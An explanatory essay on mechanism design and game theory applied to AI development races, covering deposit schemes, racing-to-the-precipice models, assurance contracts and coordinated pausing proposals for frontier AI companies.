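# Mechanism design for corporate partnerships and technology races

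## What mechanism design is and which rules of a race it can change

Mechanism design is the part of game theory that starts from a desired outcome and works backwards to rules under which self-interested players will produce it. Economists have used it to design auctions, voting procedures and regulation. It also applies to firms that develop new technology, whether they compete to be first or share the work in a partnership. The desired outcome is then usually a technology that is safe, useful or both, which is difficult to achieve because each firm pursues its own profits.

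Most game theory takes the rules as given and predicts how people will play. Suppose two firms are about to launch rival products, and each can test its product carefully or rush it out. The table shows one firm's profit, and the same table applies to its rival.

| | Rival tests carefully | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Test carefully | 3 | 0 |
| Rush | 4 | 1 |

Each firm earns 1 more by rushing, whatever its rival does. So both rush and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both tested carefully. A mechanism designer starts from that prediction and asks which change in the rules would lead the same two firms, just as selfish as before, to test carefully. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, calls the field the "engineering" side of economic theory for this reason. Not every race has these payoffs, but they are enough to show the method.

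Mechanism design grew out of an argument in the 1930s over whether a planned economy could do as well as a free market. The economist Leonid Hurwicz was frustrated that neither side had defined its terms. In papers of 1960 and 1972, he supplied definitions and introduced the idea of incentive compatibility. In 1977, Eric Maskin found a condition that a goal must meet before any set of rules can reliably achieve it. At about the same time, Roger Myerson and several others independently found the revelation principle, which became the field's main tool. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) awarded Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson that year's economics prize for laying the field's foundations.

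### The terms

A mechanism is a set of rules that set what each player may do or report, and what each then receives or pays. The designer is whoever writes the rules, such as a government deciding how to fund roads or a seller choosing the format of an auction. The players may also write the rules themselves, as in one of Maskin's examples, where a home buyer and a builder write their own contract.

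Designing rules is hard because players have private information, which one player knows but the designer and the other players don't. A regulator that knew which of two unreleased AI models was dangerous could simply forbid its release, but usually only the company knows. The rules have to get players to reveal such information even though they may gain by hiding it.

Maskin shows that this is possible with a small example. An energy authority must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. It wants oil if the two care mainly about the present and gas if they care about the future, but only they know which is true. Asking them doesn't work, because Alice prefers gas to oil in both cases and Bob prefers oil to gas. Alice would always say they care about the future and Bob would always say the present, so the authority would end up tossing a coin. Instead, it can pick the fuel from a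 grid by letting Alice choose the row and Bob the column. The top row holds oil and coal, and the bottom row holds nuclear power and gas. Because their opinions of coal and nuclear power differ between the two cases, their selfish choices lead to oil when oil is right and gas when gas is right, even though the authority doesn't know in advance which case is true.

"Steer" here refers to an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. In the testing game, the only equilibrium is for both firms to rush. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each player does at least as well by following its rules as by secretly breaking them. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) separates the problem of hidden information, such as how capable an unreleased model is, from that of hidden action, such as whether a company ran the tests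 it reported.

A scheme must also meet the participation constraint, which means that each player does at least as well by joining as by staying out. Budget balance means that the scheme pays out no more money than it takes in, so it needs none from outside. A commitment is a promise that others can rely on because its maker would lose by breaking it. The two firms in the testing game could promise each other to be careful, but each would gain 1 by breaking its promise, so these promises are not commitments.

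### A deposit that makes care pay

Now change one rule. Before the game starts, each firm hands a deposit of 2 to a neutral holder. An inspector then checks both firms, and catches a firm that rushes with probability *p*. A firm that the inspector catches forfeits its deposit. Everybody else gets the money back. Rushing now costs 2*p* on average, and the profits become:

| | Rival tests carefully | Rival rushes |
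|---|---|---|
| Test carefully | 3 | 0 |
| Rush | 4 − 2*p* | 1 − 2*p* |

Against a careful rival, care is better if 3 is more than 4 − 2*p*, which means that *p* is more than one half. Against a rival that rushes, care is better if 0 is more than 1 − 2*p*, which again means that *p* is more than one half. The threshold is the same in both columns because the gain from rushing is 1 in both. At *p* = 0.6, for instance, a firm compares 3 with 2.8 if its rival is careful, and 0 with −0.2 if its rival rushes. When *p* is above one half, a firm does best to test carefully, whatever it believes its rival will do.

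In general, the deposit times the chance of detection must exceed the gain from cheating. If the gain is 1, the deposit must be more than 1 when the inspector catches every cheat, and more than 10 when the inspector catches one in ten. If the inspector sometimes accuses a careful firm by mistake, the deterrent is weaker, because it depends on how much cheating raises a firm's chance of being accused.

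If both firms join, each earns 3 and recovers its deposit, compared with 1 without the scheme. But this result requires the scheme to bind both firms or neither. If one firm could stay out while the other remained bound, the outsider would rush and earn 4. The bound firm would still do better by taking care than by rushing, but it would earn 0, so neither firm would want to be the one that joined.

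In *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, Gerber and Wichardt (2007) built this condition into a mechanism for any number of players who share a common benefit, with climate treaties in mind. Each player first chooses whether to pay a deposit to a third party. If any player does not pay, the third party returns all the money and the players play the original game. If all pay, those who then fail to contribute lose their deposits. Gerber and Wichardt prove that contributing is then each player's best choice whatever the others do, if the deposit exceeds the gain from cheating. They assume that the third party always sees who cheated, which is the case *p* = 1 above.

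The scheme is attractive because the holder needs little power. It only has to refuse to hand money back, and never has to collect a fine from an unwilling firm. But a firm that expects its rival to stay out loses nothing by staying out too, so there is one equilibrium in which every firm joins and another in which none does. A small fee for running the scheme does not remove the second equilibrium, so somebody still has to persuade the firms that the others will join.

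Deposits also require players who have assets to lose. Myerson gives the example of a project that needs 100 of capital and returns 240 if it succeeds. A diligent manager succeeds half the time, while one who abuses the position succeeds a quarter of the time and takes 30 in private benefits. Investors cannot tell which the manager is doing, so they can break even only if the manager puts up at least 40 of personal assets. By the same reasoning, a start-up with little money of its own is harder to hold to careful testing than a rich company, unless an investor posts the deposit for it.

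### What honest reporting costs

The deposit deals with hidden action. For hidden information, the basic result is the revelation principle. A designer can reproduce the outcome of any equilibrium, under any set of rules, with a much simpler scheme in which each player reports its private information to a trusted mediator and honesty is an equilibrium.

In the proof, the mediator asks each player for the truth, works out what that player would have said and done under the original rules, including any lies, and does it for the player. A player who could gain by lying to the mediator could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original game, which is impossible if the original strategies were an equilibrium.

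So a designer only needs to search among schemes that reward honesty. If none of them produces the desired outcome, no contract, negotiation format or agency will. The principle does not provide a mediator whom rival firms trust, and it does not guarantee that the honest equilibrium is the only one.

Myerson uses a sale to show that keeping people honest can mean giving up some worthwhile deals. An object is worth either 0 or 80 to its owner and either 20 or 100 to a buyer. Each value is equally likely, and neither person knows the other's. Suppose they trade whenever the buyer reports a higher value than the owner, at the price halfway between the two reports. If the buyer is truthful, an owner who values the object at 0 gains 30 on average by telling the truth and 45 by claiming 80, and so has a reason to lie. To keep both sides honest, a mediator must sometimes cancel a deal when the owner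 reports the high value or the buyer reports the low one. Even the best rule loses a worthwhile sale one time in twelve.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this result more generally, for one seller and one buyer whose private values are independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges. No rules can at once keep both sides honest, ensure that neither expects to lose by taking part, work without outside money, and bring about every sale in which the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

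If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the smallest subsidy that would make every worthwhile sale happen is 1/6, which equals the total expected gain from those sales. Without a subsidy, the best possible rule allows a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A little under half of the worthwhile sales then fail, but these are the ones with the smallest gains, so about 84 percent of the possible gain remains.

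Two AI companies bargaining over a licence, a merger or a payment for slowing down are much like the buyer and seller in the theorem, since each alone knows what its lead is worth. Some deals that would benefit both will fail, however well the contract is drafted. Myerson and Satterthwaite themselves give an exception, in which each value can take only two levels and a fixed price works perfectly. They also cite earlier work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, who achieved efficiency without a subsidy by dropping the participation constraint, so that some players may expect to lose. A designer who can compel the players to take part, or who can add money, can therefore achieve more than the players can alone.

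### What a designer of a race can change

A race is a contest in which finishing first is worth much more than finishing second, and moving faster reduces safety. A mechanism designer can change who may enter, what the winner gets, how much a firm loses by taking risks, what rivals learn about each other, and which promises are binding. The deposit scheme changes only how much a firm loses by taking risks and which promises are binding.

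The model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) can be used to compare these changes. Three AI companies divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models stronger. A catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are a scenario, not an estimate, so the differences between the rows below matter more than the values themselves.

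| What the designer changes | Case in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| Who may enter | Two companies race | 11% | 53% |
| Who may enter | Four companies race | 95% | 81% |
| What the winner gets | A head start counts half as much toward the prize | 8% | 49% |
| What risk costs | Each company counts all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
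| What rivals learn | Every company publishes its capability findings at once | 0.06% | 6% |
| Which promises bind | One limit on capability research binds every company | 0.06% | 6% |

Publication does so well here because no company can get ahead of the others once they all have the same findings. Real releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out. The result in the last row requires every company to adopt the slow pace. If only one does, its rivals slow down only partway, and a voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

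Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord may lower risk through extra safety effort but will not slow the race.

### Who could write the rules

The firms know the most and can write contracts with one another, but they cannot compel a rival that stays out. They also cannot get around Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem on their own, so some useful deals between them will fail.

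A government can compel firms inside its borders, but it lacks their knowledge and has no authority over their foreign competitors. Its promises may also not be credible. In a numerical example from Myerson, a ruler who is free to seize investors' capital attracts none until the ruler accepts about an even chance of losing power after any attempt to seize it. Firms have the same reason to doubt a government that promises them a prize, or lenient treatment if they report their failures. The officials who enforce the government's rules also need incentives.

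Buyers and funders bring outside money, which relaxes the budget-balance constraint. A buyer can refuse to pay for a product that fails a safety standard but cannot stop the firm from selling it to others. A funder can make joining attractive but has no leverage over a firm that does not need the money.

No designer can compel everyone in a race that crosses borders. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects on this ground to three common proposals: making developers liable for harm, having the winner share its gains, and verifying what happens during a development sprint. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary matchmaker that would arrange deals in which AI companies share data or computing power, and would spend its fees on safety research. Companies would use it as long as the fee stayed below both the gain from the deal and the cost of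 arranging the same deal directly.

That meets the participation constraint, but Kapelko acknowledges that the deals also speed up the companies that make them. The fees must therefore pay for enough research to offset the added danger. If too much of that research also makes models more capable, the matchmaker accelerates the race it was meant to calm.

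## Why firms race faster than any of them wants

The testing game assumed that a firm earns more by rushing. Economists have traced that gain to a prize that goes only to whoever finishes first, an explanation they developed for patents decades before anyone applied it to AI.

### Patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, modelled identical firms that all want to make the same invention. Each firm pays for its research once, at the start. It cannot know when the research will succeed, but a larger payment makes success more likely in any given year. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize, and the others lose what they spent.

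Suppose the prize is worth 100 on the day of the invention, the interest rate is 4 percent, and every 1 that a firm spends adds 0.01 to its yearly rate of success. The equilibrium then depends on the number of firms as follows:

| Firms | Each spends | All spend together | Average wait for the invention | Expected profit of all firms together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 6.3 years | 64 |
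| 2 | 24.9 | 49.7 | 2.0 years | 43 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 64.6 | 1.5 years | 30 |

Two or three firms would also do best as a group by spending 16 in total. They spend far more because each considers only its own chance of winning. When one of two firms spends a little extra, the invention comes slightly sooner, which benefits the pair. But the firm also wins some races that its rival would have won, and those wins are worth a lot to the firm but add nothing to the pair's total. Two firms get the invention about four years earlier than one would, but those years are worth less to them than the extra 34 they spend.

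Loury found the same pattern more generally. As rivals join, each firm spends less, but the invention arrives sooner. For any number of firms, each spends more than would be best for all. Where very small research programmes are inefficient, too many firms also enter the race. These results exclude any value the invention has to people other than its owner. If that value is large, some of the extra speed may be worth paying for.

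*Market structure and innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes one of Loury's assumptions by having firms pay for research as they go, until one of them wins. Each firm then spends more as rivals join, the reverse of Loury's result. Extra rivals are likely to end the race sooner, so each firm expects to pay its running costs for less time and can afford to spend at a higher rate. Loury's findings that firms overspend and that too many enter still hold. AI companies pay for staff and much of their computing power month by month, so Lee and Wilde's version probably fits them better.

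*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) groups these two models with one by Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), which also links the number of firms to the speed of research through a single investment choice. In this literature, a race at worst wastes money, and research creates no danger that the firms share.

### When speed costs safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added the danger of a disaster. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

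A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a firm regards losing to a rival as 40 percent as bad as disaster. They add that the disaster need not be extinction, since an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology would also leave every firm with nothing.

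Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, because its AI works with that probability. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore prefers to overtake if *s* is more than Δ/*e*, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety.

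The average risk follows from the average lead. When *n* teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and μ, the best is ahead of the second best by μ/(*n* + 1) on average. Dividing by enmity gives the winner's average safety, so if μ is below *e*, the average chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)).

With μ = 0.5 and *e* = 1, the risk is 83 percent for two teams and 92 percent for five. More teams raise the risk because the runner-up is then usually closer behind. Halving the enmity between five teams lowers the risk to 83 percent, exactly as much as removing three of them would. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because the outcome then depends more on skill and less on corner-cutting. At μ = 2, where a longer version of the formula applies, two teams with an enmity of 1 face a risk of 42 percent.

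None of the teams wants this result. The most capable team wins in equilibrium, but it would also win if every team chose complete safety, so the cuts in safety only stop the second team from overtaking it. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and *e* = 1, each team's expected payoff before it learns its capability is 1/2 if both are completely safe and 1/12 if they race.

The percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts, but the direction of the effects is informative. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams, all of which reduce either enmity or the number of teams. But they also found that extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

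### Racing for a prize with negative value

A firm in that model trades speed directly for safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm instead divides a limited budget between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI brings catastrophe but delays its arrival.

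If more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger part of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it, but the firms still race.

Some invented numbers show how that can be rational. Suppose that for every firm winning is worth 10, losing 0 and catastrophe −100, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent whoever wins. A firm then expects 8 − 20, or −12, if it arrives first, and −20 if a rival does. It would prefer that nobody built AGI, an outcome worth 0, but if somebody is going to build it, the firm would rather get there first. The expected loss of 20 from catastrophe is the same whoever wins, so it cancels out of the comparison and leaves only the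 prize. Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses the same cancellation to model the race between the United States and China.

The firm in this example also ignores the harm its risks do to its rivals and everybody else, which economists call a hazard externality. In Gan's model, this externality accounted for much but not all of the danger.

In its account of the work, UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda teach, applies the result to AI executives who warn of catastrophe while investing billions in development. Warning and investing are consistent if a firm cannot escape the danger by leaving the race. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that binds every firm relieves the pressure to keep pace. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities,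 and the heads of several rival companies soon agreed. The model can explain that agreement, but it does not rule out the critics' explanation, which Fudenberg and Koh also record, that government intervention could mainly protect established firms' profits.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer on arrival if the market is below the critical size, and more dangerous if the market is above it. A cap on computing power may therefore reduce the danger in a crowded industry and increase it in one with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors first and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources to work on safety as well as new capability.

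A firm can also ease the race by committing to move slowly and spend more on safety. If its rivals believe it, they should slow down in response, and all the firms can end up better off. A government could also sponsor a cautious project of its own. Adding a competitor would normally make the race worse, but one that puts safety before speed can lead private firms to take more care. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that these policies improve welfare only in some environments, so the case for any one of them depends on how many firms are racing and what resources they have.

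### Whether more rivals make it worse

A year earlier, one of the same three economists had reached the opposite result about the effect of the number of players. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) considered players who each decide how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and those with more powerful technology are more likely to win it.

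Polborn's historical example is the wartime fear that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, at first thought it better to accept defeat by the Nazis than run any such risk. He later settled on a limit of about three chances in a million.

In this model, the danger depends only on the least careful player. Any player with tighter restrictions gives up power without making the world safer, and so loosens them. All players therefore end up equally reckless, even if they value victory differently, and the one who values it most sets the level. Having no restrictions is always an equilibrium. Safer equilibria may also exist, unless a small advantage in power is nearly certain to decide the contest. In that case, players drop every restriction even if they care little about winning.

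Extra rivals reduce recklessness because a small gain in power is less likely to decide a contest among many players. The benefit of loosening restrictions is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This fraction is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. Two rivals are the worst case as long as the player keenest to win would gain less from victory than it would lose in a catastrophe. If it would gain more, Polborn's formula implies that a third rival adds to the danger.

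The two results differ because the models make different assumptions about how a new rival affects risk. In Polborn's earlier model, all the players face the same unknown danger point, so a second reckless player adds nothing to the risk created by the first. In the later model, a new firm takes a share of the industry's resources and puts more of that share into speed. A single danger point suits a question of physics, such as whether the atmosphere can burn. It suits AI less well if companies build different systems that can fail in different ways, because each company then adds its own chance of disaster. That favours the view that fewer developers are safer, but neither model is based on data from real firms.

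### Which game the firms are playing

The testing game, in which each firm does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, is a prisoner's dilemma. People who argue that AI companies or countries cannot slow down usually have this game in mind. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most growth but each side sabotages the other.

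A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, disputes this. It considers two players who can each build a superintelligent AI or pause. If neither builds, nothing changes. If one builds, it wins unless its AI causes a catastrophe, which ruins both. If both build, each is equally likely to win, and the chance of catastrophe is the same as with one builder. Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing −10 and catastrophe −90. With a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, one player's payoffs are:

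| 5 percent risk | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −14 |
| Build | 5 | −4.5 |

Building is better in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the payoffs change:

| 20 percent risk | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −26 |
| Build | −10 | −18 |

A firm still does better to build if its rival builds, but it now does better to pause if its rival pauses. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, as the essay calls it, with one equilibrium in which both firms pause and another in which both build. The switch happens at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, where the expected gain from winning equals the expected loss from catastrophe. That threshold would be 1 percent if catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if the harm and the benefit were equally large.

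The assumption that a second builder adds no danger is doubtful, since Armstrong and colleagues show how competition itself can reduce safety. Suppose instead that the risk is 5 percent if one player builds at its own pace and 30 percent if both race:

| 5 percent risk alone, 30 percent in a race | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −14 |
| Build | 5 | −27 |

Now each player wants to build if the other pauses and to pause if the other builds, which makes this a game of chicken. In each of its two stable outcomes, one player builds and the other pauses, and each player prefers the outcome in which it builds. If neither knows what the other will do, in equilibrium each builds with a probability of 28 percent, so both build about one time in 13.

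The right remedy depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma above, information and goodwill are not enough, because a player that is sure its rival will pause still gains 5 by building. An expected penalty for building of more than 9.5 makes pausing the best choice whatever the rival does. A penalty between 5 and 9.5 only turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which each player pauses if it expects the other to.

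In the assurance game, no penalty is necessary. With the payoffs above, each player pauses if it thinks its rival is more than 44 percent likely to pause. Inspection can therefore help by raising each player's confidence in the other, even if the inspector has no power to punish.

In Chicken, the firms need a rule about who gives way, or a penalty that stops both from building. An expected penalty of just over 5 is enough, because each firm already prefers to pause when its rival builds. If one firm binds itself to pause, it encourages its rival to build, although the risk is then 5 percent rather than 30. Binding itself to build forces the rival to give way, so each firm has a reason to do this first, and they may end up racing as a result.

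Unlike the firms in the tables, real firms choose their speed continually and can respond to one another. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, two firms develop their technology while safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm passes the level that safety research has reached, and becomes more likely the further that firm goes. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If both firms slow to the pace of safety research, each gives up (1 − *g*)α in growth from its own capability but avoids a loss of (1 − *g*)β from its rival's. Slowing together therefore costs each firm (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that slows alone gives up the full (1 − *g*)α.

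Fudenberg and Koh compare these costs with the danger of racing, which they express as a single constant rate of disaster. If that rate is below the cost of slowing together, the firms cannot keep to a safe pace. If it is above the cost of slowing alone, racing at top speed is not an equilibrium, because the leading firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. If it is between the two costs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, much as in the assurance game. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half of top speed, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. If safety research speeds up to nine tenths of top speed, the range falls to between 0.1 and 0.2, and much smaller dangers are then enough to support pacing.

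Whether firms can slow down without a penalty depends on how dangerous they think the technology is and how much they want to win. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more, and concludes that the leading companies' views make an agreement feasible. A RAND report also weighs the advantage of arriving first against the risks, but suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

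Disagreement between the firms about the risk makes an agreement harder than the essay suggests. Suppose one firm puts the risk at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent, with the payoffs in the first two tables. The optimistic firm builds regardless of what its rival does. The worried firm foresees this and builds too, because it expects −18 from building and −26 from pausing. One optimistic firm is enough to restart the race, just as the keenest player in Polborn's model sets the level of recklessness for everyone. A penalty would then have to deter only the optimistic firm, but it would have to be large enough to do so given that firm's own lower estimate of the risk.

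## The view that firms can restrain one another by conditional promises

Firms that want to slow down but fear that rivals will overtake them can promise to slow down if the rivals do too. They can write the promise into a contract, or they can watch each other and speed up again if anyone cheats. Either way, the firms design the mechanism themselves, and the threat of a renewed race deters cheating as a fine would. The approach is attractive because firms know more about their own models than any government does and do not have to wait for a law.

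### What makes a firm return its rival's restraint

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the conditions under which AI companies could restrain one another. All three were then at OpenAI. In the paper's terms, a company cooperates if it keeps its spending on safety at an acceptable level and defects if it spends less. Companies that cooperate on safety can still compete on research and products.

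Suppose a company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*. It earns *a* if both cooperate, *b* if only it does, *c* if only its rival does, and *d* if neither does. Cooperating is then the better choice if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each of the five factors that Askell and colleagues identify changes a different term. Trust raises *p*, and a larger shared gain from caution raises *a*. Cooperation also becomes more likely if a company loses less when it cooperates and its rival defects (a higher *b*), gains less by defecting when its rival cooperates (a lower *c*), or suffers more when both defect (a lower *d*).

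In the testing game, where *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, a firm does better to rush however much it trusts its rival. But customers may learn to avoid hastily tested products, so that a firm that rushes against a careful rival earns 2.5 instead of 4. Care is then the better choice if the firm is more than 67 percent sure that its rival will be careful. If a firm that is careful alone also earns 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 50 percent. If, in addition, accidents scare buyers away from both firms when both rush, so that each earns 0.5 instead of 1, care is the better choice at any level of trust above zero.

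Trust and distrust are also self-reinforcing. A company that shows what it is doing gives its rival more reason to cooperate, which gives the company more reason to continue.

Repeating the game also helps firms restrain one another. If they play the original testing game every year, each can promise to test carefully until the other rushes, and to rush from then on. A firm that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every year after that. The threat therefore deters cheating as long as each firm values next year's profit at least a third as much as this year's. For this reason, Askell and colleagues consider single-round games too pessimistic, but they add that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round. A firm that can get decisively ahead within a year has little to fear from its rival's response the year after.

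In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The promise leaves a lot of room for argument about which projects share OpenAI's values and what counts as close.

### Contracts that take effect only together

An assurance contract binds nobody until enough others have signed, so no one risks being the only one to keep a promise. *Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) analyses a version in which neighbours each offer money for a streetlight. A collector buys the light if the offers cover its cost, and otherwise returns all the money.

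Suppose the light costs 90 and three neighbours each value it at 50. If two of them offer 30 each, the third gets a light worth 50 by offering 30, and gets nothing by offering less. At these offers, nobody can free-ride, because the light needs all three contributions. All three offering nothing is also an equilibrium, since none of them would pay 90 alone. Bagnoli and Lipman exclude this outcome with a stricter definition of equilibrium, in which players avoid choices that can never do better than some alternative and allow for a small chance that others make mistakes. In every equilibrium that remains, the neighbours buy the light if it is worth more to them together than it costs.

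That result assumes that each neighbour knows what the light is worth to the others, although a little uncertainty does little harm. It also requires a single yes-or-no choice. If the neighbours could buy anything from one to ten lights, one round of offers would no longer guarantee the best number, so Bagnoli and Lipman added further rounds. The speed of AI development is also a matter of degree, so companies would probably have to negotiate a slowdown in steps.

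Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, took the outcome in which nobody signs more seriously. In his example, a town needs a dike against a flood. Each resident gains 900 if everyone helps to build it, and 950 by staying at home while the others do. A resident who works on a dike that is never finished loses 100. If the mayor promises to start only when enough people turn up, nobody risks losing 100, but the temptation to stay at home remains. To remove that temptation, the mayor must refuse to start unless everyone turns up.

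AI companies face a stronger version of this temptation to stay out. If a pact takes effect once four out of five companies sign, the fifth can race ahead and may win the whole prize. The pact therefore has to include every company that could win.

Even then, each company may refuse because it expects the others to, as in the deposit scheme of Gerber and Wichardt. Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, pays a bonus to those who sign if the contract fails. Suppose that in the testing game an enforceable contract obliges both firms to test carefully if both sign, and obliges neither if one refuses. One firm's profits are then:

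| | Rival signs | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a plain contract | 3 | 1 |
| Sign a contract with a bonus of 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Refuse | 1 | 1 |

With the bonus, each firm does better by signing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore sign, and the sponsor who offered the bonus never has to pay it. Adding the same bonus would also fix the deposit scheme.

Experiments support the idea on a small scale. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) describes a laboratory test by Cason and Zubrickas in which refund bonuses increased the provision of public goods. Tabarrok has since run further experiments with both of them and reports in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the bonuses work. People in a laboratory have much less at stake than an AI company, so these results mainly show that players understand the incentive.

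Private information is a bigger difficulty. Tabarrok considered a large group in which each person's value for the good is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and only that person knows it. A profit-maximizing sponsor then sets terms under which the contract succeeds only about half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. A later post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that such contracts cannot raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

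A pact between AI companies needs only a few signatories, and everyone knows who they are. But a sponsor does not know whether each company would rather they all slow down than all race. If one would not, it will refuse to sign, and the others will sign to collect the bonus, so the sponsor will pay for a pact that never takes effect.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

These contracts start to bind when enough firms have signed. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme that starts when somebody finds a danger. The two researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divide it into five steps:

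1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
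4. The developer isolates the failed model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The third step changes the incentives most. Without it, a company that finds a danger in its own model has to stop while its rivals catch up, so it has a reason not to look very hard. If its rivals must stop as well, the company loses less of its lead when it finds a danger.

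Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers:

| Version | Who tests the models | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, with penalties in the contract | The developers together |
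| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all of them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

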